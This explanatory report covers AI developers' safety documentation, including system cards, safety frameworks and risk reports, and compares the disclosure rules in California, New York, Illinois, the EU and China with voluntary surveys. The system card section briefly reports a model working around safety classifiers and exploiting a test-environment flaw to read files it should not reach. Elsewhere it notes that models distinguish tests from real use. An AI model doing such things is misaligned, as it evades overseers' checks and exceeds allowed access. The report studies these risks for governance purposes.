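# Mandatory and voluntary safety documentation for AI developers before release

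## What safety documentation is and what makes it reliable

Safety documentation is the written record of how a developer tested an AI model, what dangers it found, what safeguards it added and why it released the model. Companies that train general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots and coding assistants, publish much of this record on their websites. Business customers read it before building on a model, researchers use it to compare companies, and regulators can use it to start an investigation. Companies at first wrote these documents voluntarily, but since 2025 the European Union and some US states have made parts of the record compulsory. It is still unclear whether a company writes a more trustworthy document when it is barred from releasing a model without one than when it has only promised one. It is also unclear when a company with a lot to gain will evade the requirement.

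### The documents and where they came from

The oldest of these documents is the model card, which Margaret Mitchell and eight colleagues proposed in 2019 as a standard sheet to accompany a trained model. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), a report from NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, lists a model card's contents as basic facts about the model, intended uses and predictable unintended ones, performance across different groups and settings, the training and test data, and ethical caveats. In 2022 Meta proposed a "system card" for products in which several models work together. Both names now mean the document a developer publishes about one model, covering its abilities, tests, risks and safeguards.

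A safety framework is broader than a card. It is a company's standing policy on which dangers it tests for, at what thresholds it acts, and how. The evaluation group METR introduced the idea in 2023, and twelve companies had published a framework by the time of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Most have an if-then structure. The company names a dangerous capability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and tests whether a model is getting close to it. If it is, the company promises stronger safeguards and tighter security, and in most frameworks it also promises to halt if it cannot provide them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is a current example.

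The newest type is the risk report, which covers all of a company's models at a given date and argues for an estimate of their overall risk. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) tested the format, and Anthropic made it a regular publication in February 2026. Risk reports are for people who want to know whether the company as a whole has its risks under control, whereas readers of a system card mostly want to know about the model they are about to use.

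Governments became involved in 2023, when the White House obtained a first round of voluntary commitments from AI companies, including one to work towards sharing information about dangerous capabilities. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. Binding laws followed in the EU and California. The EU's AI Act is accompanied by a Code of Practice that providers of general-purpose models may sign to show how they comply. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. Even so, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote in the *International AI Safety Report* that most risk management remained voluntary, with a few jurisdictions beginning to make some practices legal requirements.

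### Inside one system card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, runs past 200 pages, which shows how far the form has grown from a standard sheet. Fable and Mythos are one model with two sets of safeguards, stricter for the general public and looser for vetted users. The card gives notes on training data, then reports results in seven areas, including catastrophic risks, cyberattack, resistance to misuse, the model's own conduct, and performance on ordinary work.

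The chapter on chemical and biological weapons is a good example of the reasoning in such a document. Anthropic sets two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known weapon, and CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts a team would need to develop a new one. On two long virology tasks relevant to CB-1, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87; the company considers scores above 0.80 notable. Specialists also worked through weapons scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4, with 4 reserved for the insight of a world-leading expert. No one gave a 4, and the biologists' median rating was 2. One chemist gave a 0, while two others found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist. Anthropic concluded that the model may cross CB-1 but does not cross CB-2, though it expressed some uncertainty about CB-2, and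 it kept the corresponding safeguards in place.

Anthropic published the numbers, but the conclusion is the judgment of a company that wants to sell the model. It ran most of the tests in-house, with outside evaluators contributing to some. It did include unflattering findings. Its monitoring had caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers, in a class of incidents that made up less than 0.01% of monitored outputs. An outside tester also saw the model exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it should not have reached.

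A card also records how the company applied its own framework. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the framework's "High" level for cybersecurity roughly means that a model removes an existing bottleneck to attacks at scale. The model passed the company's thresholds on all three of its tests, which OpenAI described as necessary but not sufficient for High. OpenAI treated the model as High anyway because it could not rule that level out. Not every release gets its own card. For GPT-6.1 Terra, OpenAI published the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

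### Five steps of obligation

Developers face five levels of pressure to produce these documents. A self-attested document is one that the firm writes and vouches for itself, with no outside check.

| Step | Who sets the content | Who checks it | If the document is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended guidance | Researchers, agencies or standards bodies suggest it | Nobody in particular | Nothing happens |
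| Voluntary commitment | The firm, sometimes after talks with governments | The firm, plus any outsiders it invites | Critics complain |
| Duty to publish | A law names the topics and the firm writes the text | An authority may look afterwards | The firm faces a penalty, but the model stays available |
| Release condition | A law names the topics and the firm writes the text | An authority can check that the document exists; the content may be self-attested | The firm may not lawfully release the model |
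| Approval regime | An authority sets the standard of evidence | The authority, before release | No release, and none either if the authority finds the document wanting |

By 2024, with only guidance to follow, developers were citing the same 2019 paper but filling in its headings very differently. Meta listed the sources of the training data for its first LLaMA model, with percentages, but for Llama 2 it disclosed only a "new mix of data from publicly available sources". OpenAI declined to give GPT-4's size, hardware or training method. NTIA complained that readers could not "distinguish obfuscation from unknowns", meaning that they could not tell whether a firm was hiding information or did not have it.

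A voluntary commitment lets critics hold a named firm to a text, but the firm can rewrite that text. Anthropic calls its policy "our voluntary framework" and issued five versions of it between February and July 2026. The February rewrite dropped a commitment to reduce the company's own risks to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. That may well be right, but the commitment lasted only as long as the company thought it wise. Anthropic also reports on its own progress, through a public page on how it is "meeting and working towards" its promises (Anthropic, 2026).

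SB 53, as quoted by METR, requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. These developers are big companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, which the law defines mainly by computing power. The statute lists the topics the framework must cover, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but each company sets its own thresholds.

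A duty to publish and a release condition differ only in what happens to a developer that does not comply. A rich company can weigh a fine against the value of launching a week early, but under a release condition it cannot launch without the document, provided somebody enforces the rule. A release condition still does not require anyone to read the document. An approval regime does, because an authority must read it before release and can refuse approval, as drug regulators do with new medicines. Anthropic argues that the best arrangement is likely to be an approval regime, with third parties who decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and "determine which such arguments are adequate".

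Outside checking can also happen on the lower steps, and it can matter a great deal there. It is separate from legal compulsion, and a law can provide either without the other. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined one part of Anthropic's risk report of February 2026. Most of the company's autonomy tests were no longer informative because the models scored near the top. METR pointed out that Anthropic therefore based its conclusion primarily on an internal survey of 16 staff members. No law required that review. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company's own policy requires an outside review only if the model is "highly capable", which is a very high bar, and the company considers its report "significantly redacted".

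### Five properties of a reliable document

Reliable documentation is on time, complete, accurate, kept up to date, and consistent with what the firm does. A document can have some of these properties and lack others, and checking each one requires different evidence.

Timeliness is the easiest quality to check, since anyone can compare a card's date with the release date, but it is harder to decide which release counts. Companies use their models internally before, or without, offering them to the public, and both OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) have a section on internal deployment. Anthropic expects that, in the near term, the danger of sabotage by a misaligned model will mostly concern systems in heavy use inside AI companies. A card published on launch day reaches customers on time, but it comes too late to address that danger during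 earlier internal use.

To judge whether a document is complete, a reader needs a list of what it should contain. METR's nine common elements can serve as that list for a framework, and a statute's headings can serve for a legal filing. Redactions make completeness harder to judge. Anthropic removes passages from its risk reports to protect sensitive details, such as its training methods and the names of organisations it works with. The contents list of its February 2026 report shows one appendix with no title, only a note that it was redacted, so an outsider cannot tell whether it contained anything important.

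Accuracy is even harder. Some errors are small and are found quickly. The day after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic removed a quotation that it had credited to that model but that came from an older one. A more serious error is to report test results honestly but draw the wrong conclusion about the model from them. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

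It is easy to check that a model card was published on time and has every required section filled in, but a card can pass both checks and still reach a false conclusion. In an invented example, a company called Larkfield releases a model and its card on the same day. The card reports that the model correctly answered 4 of 50 questions about handling dangerous pathogens, and concludes that it would be of little help to an attacker. The figure is accurate, but the testers used the finished product, which refuses such questions, and scored every refusal as a wrong answer. When a user gets past the refusals with a well-known trick, the same model answers 41 correctly.

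Real developers know about this problem. OpenAI counts refusals as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic took several of its biology scores from an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 that lacked the training that makes it refuse. Readers know about these choices because both companies documented them.

Currency means that the document keeps up with the model. Two days after releasing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic posted a list of corrections and noted that the earlier text had described the initial version of one set of safeguards. Risk reports also become outdated. Anthropic's August 2026 report described the company as of 15 July, about seven weeks before Fable 5.1 came out. The company uses each new system card to explain what the new model changes in the latest report's assessment.

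Reliability also depends on whether the firm does what its document says, which outsiders can rarely observe. Anthropic lists classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous exchanges, among its main protections against biological misuse. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the most serious disclosure in the company's August risk report was that it had run 133 million contractor chats without these filters over eleven months. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that the company said it had fixed the gap, had found no evidence of misuse, and thought similar gaps might exist. The public learned of the lapse from a document Anthropic had committed to publishing, which counts in favour of voluntary reporting, but readers of the company's earlier documents could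 not have detected it.

### Why the evidence comes in pieces

Nobody has randomly assigned AI developers to compulsory and voluntary regimes, and it is hard to see how anyone could. There are only a few such companies, and those that publish the most under a voluntary regime may be the ones that would have taken the most care under any rules. Comparing the same company before and after a law does not isolate the law's effect either, because the laws arrived while models were getting stronger and companies were rewriting their own policies. Often even a single document does not belong clearly to one regime. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 under its voluntary policy and under a separate compliance framework that it wrote for SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice, but it reported the results together, so a reader cannot tell which pages exist because of the law.

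The available evidence therefore bears on narrower questions. Surveys can count what companies publish, but they provide little information about what the companies left out or got wrong. The enforcement record is the most direct evidence on AI developers, but it goes back only about a year. Economic models isolate a firm's incentives by leaving out much of what makes AI hard to test. Experiments can use random assignment, but their participants are not frontier developers. Medicines and chemicals offer decades of experience with compulsory documents, although tests for these products are much better established than those for AI.

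## What laws and voluntary frameworks ask for before a release

California, New York, Illinois, the European Union and China all require AI developers to produce some kind of safety documentation at or around a release. None of the three state laws lets an authority block a launch because the safety documents are missing. In the EU, the AI Office can request a model's withdrawal after release. Chinese regulators examine a company's file before the public can use the product.

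The three states regulate the same companies. They define a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a large frontier developer as one that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. The EU's threshold is ten times lower. Its law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. China instead regulates services for the public that could shape opinion.

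| Regime | Covered firms | What the firm must write | By when | Who receives it | Who checks it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (since January 2026) | Frontier developers; most duties apply only to large ones | Safety framework, transparency report for each model, summaries of internal-use risk | Report before or at deployment; summaries every three months | The public; a state office for the summaries | No routine check; the Attorney General can sue | $1m per violation |
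| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California | As in California, plus a statement of ownership and contacts | As in California; statement before developing, deploying or operating a model | The public; an office in the Department of Financial Services | No routine check; the Attorney General can sue | $1m, then $3m; $1,000 a day for a missing statement |
| Illinois (from January 2027; framework and audit from 2028) | As in California | As in New York | As in New York; audit every year | The public; the state emergency agency; the Attorney General | An independent auditor, yearly | As in New York |
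| EU AI Act with Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Technical documentation, safety framework, Model Report | Model Report by market placement, or up to 15 business days later | The AI Office; sometimes a summary for the public | The AI Office, and outside evaluators with exceptions | €15m or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher; possible withdrawal |
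| China, generative AI measures (since August 2023) | Public services that can shape opinion | Security assessment and filing | Before public launch, in practice | The internet regulator | The internet regulator | Suspension of the service, plus penalties under other laws |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Companies that signed | Safety framework | February 2025 | The public; trusted bodies for sensitive details | Nobody in particular | None |
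| G7 Hiroshima reporting framework (2025) | Organisations that volunteer | Answers to a questionnaire | Yearly cycle | The OECD, which publishes them | Nobody in particular | None |

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 requires a company-wide safety framework and a transparency report for each model (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). The legislature no longer relied on voluntary reporting because it found that, although developers had made safety frameworks an industry practice, "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient".

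A large frontier developer's framework must cover ten topics, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the safeguards it applies, its use of outside evaluators, its protection of unreleased models against theft, and the risks of using models inside the company. The company must describe how it "approaches" each topic but doesn't have to meet a minimum standard. A company that rarely uses outside evaluators could probably comply by describing the few occasions when it does.

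The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It could therefore loosen a threshold, release a model under the looser one, and explain the change a few weeks later. The text is unclear about whether the old or the new version would bind the company in the meantime.

The transparency report is due "before, or concurrently with" the deployment of a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. A company can post it at launch, which gives customers and officials no time to read it first. Deployment means making the model available to a third party, except when the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A company can therefore use a model internally for months without having to publish a report. Each company explains in its own framework how it decides whether a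 modification is substantial enough to require a new report.

Every frontier developer's report must give basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under their framework. A system card that contains all this satisfies the requirement.

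Catastrophic risk here means only the risk that a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model giving expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, committing a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Much of the content of a 200-page card, such as the model's performance on ordinary work, is still voluntary.

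The company reports on internal use to the state instead of the public. A large frontier developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. They give officials some information about the period before launch, but their value depends on the assessments the company chose to carry out. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone, within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

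The provision that bears most directly on accuracy bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also bars large frontier developers from misleading people about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. Larkfield, the invented company that scored refusals as wrong answers and concluded that its model was harmless, might well avoid liability. The Attorney General would have to show that its conclusion was materially misleading, and Larkfield could reply that it had honestly followed a common testing method.

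Companies may also redact trade secrets and anything whose publication would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit and keep the full text for five years.

A large frontier developer that fails to publish a required document, misleads the public, fails to report an incident or departs from its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can sue to collect the penalty. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum is 0.01% of that revenue, although several violations could add up. Smaller frontier developers must also publish the basic report, but the penalty clause does not cover them.

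### The company writes the standard it must meet

SB 53 turns a company's voluntary promise into a legal duty by requiring the company to comply with its own framework, but the company still decides how demanding that framework is. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while government bodies verify their claims. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute 2026) argues that lawmakers should begin with compulsory disclosure because AI develops too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. This argument is persuasive, since recent models score near the top of many older tests. If the legislature had fixed particular tests and scores in 2025, some of them would already be useless.

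The drawback is that the penalties fall on companies that make specific promises. Suppose Larkfield promises extra safeguards for any model that scores 60 or more on a pathogen test, while a competitor promises them only at 90 or more. If both companies release a model that scores 70 and neither adds the safeguards, only Larkfield has broken the law, though the two models are equally dangerous. Larkfield's lawyers would presumably advise it to raise its threshold or replace the number with a vaguer phrase.

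The statute relies more on trusting developers than on checking their documents. The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports, but the statute doesn't require any official to review a framework or a transparency report, and it doesn't give the Office access to the tests behind them. The Attorney General would usually have to learn about a problem from someone else.

That person might be an employee. SB 53 protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not retaliate against them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues that the company poses a specific and substantial danger to the public through catastrophic risk. It also may not retaliate against them for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the transparency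 rules. A tester who knows that a card misstates her results can therefore report it without showing that anyone is in danger.

Large frontier developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee sues and shows that her disclosure contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. Staff in other jobs, such as a sales engineer who sees the test results, have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

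### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois copied most of California's text, including the ten framework topics and the deadline for transparency reports. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the three laws as a de facto national standard, since frontier developers will operate in all three states.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires companies to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, slightly more than California requires. They have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. An office in the Department of Financial Services receives the internal-use summaries and must approve any departure from the three-month schedule. It can also write further rules, including one that would require companies to submit their frameworks.

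New York's lawmakers first passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act. According to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, it required companies to adopt safety protocols before releasing a model and to give them to the authorities. Penalties ran up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed that act in December 2025 after negotiating amendments, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The final text omits the third-party audits and whistleblower protections that appeared in earlier versions, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

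The amended act bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. It requires the statement to include the company's names and addresses, its main owners and three contact people, but nothing about whether any model is safe. The office can require more information, so it might be able to add safety material later. A company that ignores the rule faces a fine of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year, plus its unpaid share of the office's costs.

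Illinois has the same filing rule, with yearly renewal, and the same 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Its main addition is an annual outside audit. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) describe the audit as a significant step beyond the other two states. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026.

From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require a large frontier developer to hire an auditor with expertise in frontier-model safety. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the result. The auditor can read unredacted documents, although the company may forbid copying or require the auditor to read them on its premises. The auditor then states whether the company has substantially complied with the rules on frameworks and reports, describes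 any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

An auditor with that access could catch a company that ignores its own framework, or perhaps a card that misdescribes the tests. The auditor does not have to judge whether the framework is strict enough. Because the audit is annual, a model could be on sale for most of a year before an outsider looks at the files. The state has a right only to the redacted report.

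It is unclear when Illinois will start requiring transparency reports. The act requires the framework and the audit from 2028 but sets no separate date for the reports, which suggests they are due from January 2027, when the act takes effect. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* gives 2028 instead, which is also plausible because a large developer's report must summarise assessments under the framework, and the framework is not compulsory until 2028.

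Illinois also copied California's whistleblower protections for covered employees and its anonymous internal reporting channel, but not its rules on burden of proof and court orders. New York's act has no whistleblower section, so officials there have fewer ways to learn that a published document is wrong.

### The EU AI Act and the Model Report

The European Commission's *Article 53* (2026) requires providers of general-purpose models to draw up technical documentation on how they trained and tested a model, keep it current, and give it to the AI Office on request. They must also inform businesses that build on the model and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests in which people try to make the model misbehave, and assess and mitigate the risks they find, according to Mishcon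 de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*.

Neither article sets a due date for a safety report, but the Code of Practice does. A company that does not sign the Code must show compliance another way. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta is not on the list, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

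The main document under that chapter is the Model Report, which must be more detailed than a Californian transparency report, where summaries are enough. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the provider must justify in detail why it considers the model's risks acceptable and state the conditions under which that justification would fail. It must give all the evaluation results relevant to systemic risk, and explain how its testers scored each test and tried to bring out the model's full abilities. It must also attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. An official reading those samples would probably have caught Larkfield's mistake, because they would have shown refusals that the company had counted as wrong answers.

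European providers also set much of their own standard, since they promise to go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable under criteria they define. The Code limits this choice somewhat. For the main risks, including biological weapons and loss of control, a provider must set measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, include at least one tier that the model has not reached, and allow a safety margin. The provider must explain these choices to officials who can see the full results.

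A signatory must complete a full risk assessment before placing a model on the market. It must approve its framework internally at least two weeks before then, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval. The Model Report must reach the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market.

A provider that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith may deliver the report up to 15 business days late, but it must send an interim report without delay. The interim report contains the reasons for going ahead and any material changes to the wider risk landscape, but it need not include the test results. Officials might therefore first see the test results about three weeks after customers have started using the model.

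The duty continues after release. If a provider deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines its safety justification, it must finish the updated report before offering the changed version. For its most capable models, it must send an update at least every six months, unless the model has not changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month.

The AI Office receives the Model Report without redactions, apart from any that national security law requires, and must respect its confidentiality. The public may see very little of it, because signatories publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and they can remove commercially sensitive details. In California, by contrast, developers publish the main documents and give the state few unpublished ones.

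The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), its powers include demanding documents, obtaining access to a model and imposing fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For the company with $10 billion in revenue, 3% is $300 million, or 300 times California's cap on a single violation. In serious cases, the Office can also request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The European Commission (2026) prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and keeps the formal powers for cases where those talks are not enough.

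Providers of models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The later date applies to OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter named in July 2025 as examples of the most advanced models then on the EU market. The extension matters less as companies replace those models.

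Protection for European whistleblowers comes mainly from general EU law. The Code's examples of a healthy risk culture include banning retaliation and telling staff about the company's whistleblower policy every year. The chairs considered existing protections limited and asked the AI Office for a dedicated reporting channel, which the Commission opened in November 2025.

### China's assessment and filing

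The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services in 2023. Under Article 17, a provider whose service can shape public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. The Measures do not cover internal deployment or any other development or use of a model that is not offered to the public in mainland China.

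China's cybersecurity standards committee set out the assessment in its Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service of February 2024. The company, or an assessor it hires, must manually inspect at least 4,000 samples of training data and find at least 96% acceptable. The company also needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the model's answers to 1,000 questions sampled from it must pass.

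These are fixed pass marks, which the American and European texts do not have. They mostly concern prohibited content, such as political material, discrimination and violations of other people's rights, so a good score is weak evidence about whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

For generative AI, the authorities in practice examine the algorithm filing before public launch and issue a filing number, which the provider has to display. On paper the filing looks like a notification, because the older rules that Article 17 refers to give a provider ten working days to file after it starts the service.

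### The Seoul and Hiroshima frameworks

The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to publish their frameworks. They promised to assess risks before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training. They also promised to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

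That last promise goes further than SB 53, which requires a company to hold a model back only if the company's own framework does. But no authority can penalise a signatory for breaking the promise, and each signatory sets its own thresholds. The companies also agreed to be open about how they carry out the commitments, except where publication would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. They did not promise a separate document for each model.

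The code of conduct that the G7 countries adopted in October 2023 through the Hiroshima AI Process calls on developers to publish a transparency report for every significant new release. In February 2025, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched a reporting framework to monitor the code. Organisations answer a questionnaire in seven parts, on matters such as risk evaluation, incident management and the labelling of AI-generated content, and the OECD publishes the answers. The common questions make companies easier to compare. But the answers describe an organisation's general practices on a yearly cycle, so a company can release several models between reports.

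### Where a release depends on a document

None of these regimes requires an authority to accept the developer's account of a frontier model's most dangerous capabilities before the model is released. China has something close to an approval regime, but its assessment mainly covers content and applies only to services offered to the public.

California, New York and Illinois require companies to publish a transparency report before or at deployment. If a company launches without one, the Attorney General can only seek a penalty for the missing report, since these acts provide no way to take the model off the market. The report can also be read as a condition of launch, because launching without it breaks the law and a cautious company will wait until it is ready.

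New York and Illinois forbid a company to operate without a disclosure statement, so the statement is formally a condition of release. But this doesn't make release depend on safety, because a company can meet the requirement without having tested anything.

The Code of Practice is harder to classify, but it is best described as a supervised reporting duty with a possible recall. Signatories must finish their risk assessment before release, and the AI Office can request a model's withdrawal, which gives the duty more force than a fine alone. However, signing is voluntary, providers do not need the AI Office's consent to release a model, and the permitted delay lets them lawfully put it on sale before the full report exists.

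Under another chapter of the AI Act, providers of high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring, must complete their technical documentation before they place the system on the market. EU lawmakers have postponed that part of the Act until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

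## Surveys of what AI developers publish by choice

Until late 2025, almost no law in Europe or the United States required AI developers to publish specific information about the safety of their models. The documents they released from 2023 to 2025 are therefore the best record of what companies publish by choice, and several research teams have scored them against checklists. Almost every company describes what its models can do, but far fewer explain their tests in enough detail for an outsider to repeat them. Companies also often change their promises and products without listing what changed.

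### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers from Stanford, Princeton and MIT have run the Foundation Model Transparency Index since 2023. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that other products build on. A company earns one point for each of 100 yes-or-no indicators it meets, such as disclosing the energy used in training or publishing its risk tests at release. For the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), two researchers scored every company separately. They agreed 89.4% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. The companies then saw their draft scores, and their replies raised the scores by almost 10 points on average.

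| Edition | Companies scored | Where the information came from | Average | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | The researchers searched public documents | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | Companies wrote reports for the Index | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | Seven companies wrote reports; the researchers searched for the other six | 40 (40.69 exactly) | 95 |

Scores in 2025 ranged from 14 for xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney to 95 for IBM, the highest result in any edition. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba were in between, averaging 36.

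Average scores rose in 2024 and fell in 2025, but the researchers changed their method both times, so the changes may not simply reflect how open companies were. In 2024, companies could submit their own reports for the first time, and they used them to disclose previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Much of the 21-point rise came from asking companies for this information. That is mildly encouraging for voluntary disclosure, since it suggests that companies were withholding some information out of inertia.

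In 2025 the researchers rewrote the test. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new, 36 were adapted and only 9 stayed the same. They also made points harder to earn. Under the old rules, a company could earn a point for describing its model's capabilities in terms as vague as "text generation". Now it has to list the capabilities it trained for in the later stages of development. The four companies added in 2025, xAI, Midjourney, Alibaba and DeepSeek, scored between 14 and 32. Without them, that year's average would have been about 49.

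Some of the fall was real, though. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but left them out in 2025. Companies also became less willing to take part. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Stanford CRFM, 2025) found that 74% of the companies the team contacted agreed to write a report in 2024, but only 30% in 2025. Anthropic and Mistral were among those that stopped taking part. One company that declined said its team was too busy, and another said it did not see itself as an AI developer.

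Every company faced the same harder test, so the differences between companies are more informative than the average. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, while Google lost 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2. IBM and Writer, which both sell mainly to businesses, improved. Mistral's score may have fallen partly because it chose not to submit a report, but Meta submitted one and its score still halved.

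Only some of the indicators concern safety. Others cover training data, water use or the company's largest customers, so IBM's score of 95 is not evidence that it tests for dangerous capabilities more thoroughly than OpenAI does. On safety, Wan and colleagues found that companies disclosed a wide range of evaluations but often said little about their methods. No company adequately reported how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. This is a serious gap because a model trained on the answers will get a score that overstates its ability.

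The five companies in the Index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of large developers, all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a high one. This is consistent with economic models in which companies can benefit from withholding information. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice scored slightly higher than other companies. The Code was too new in 2025 to explain much of that gap, and companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign.

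### Checking the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined whether companies kept specific promises, which a general transparency score does not show. It covered 16 companies that had made eight commitments. Fifteen made them in 2023 and Apple did in 2024. The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two authors separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6% and discussed the rest with their colleagues. Much of the disagreement came from vague commitments, such as a promise to work on "protecting children".

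The companies scored 53.3% on average. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80.0% and Google with 76.7%, while Apple scored 13.3%. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps market the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming, or adversarial testing, had covered every risk area in the commitments. Even OpenAI did not earn the points for reporting its model's limitations and appropriate uses.

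The companies scored lowest on securing model weights, the files that contain a trained model, against theft. Eleven scored zero. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only 17% fits the individual company scores it describes.

A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company kept its promise, but the company may still have kept it. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and they have good reasons to withhold security details that could help thieves. High scores can also mislead. Most companies received full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, in many cases because they had no model that produced either.

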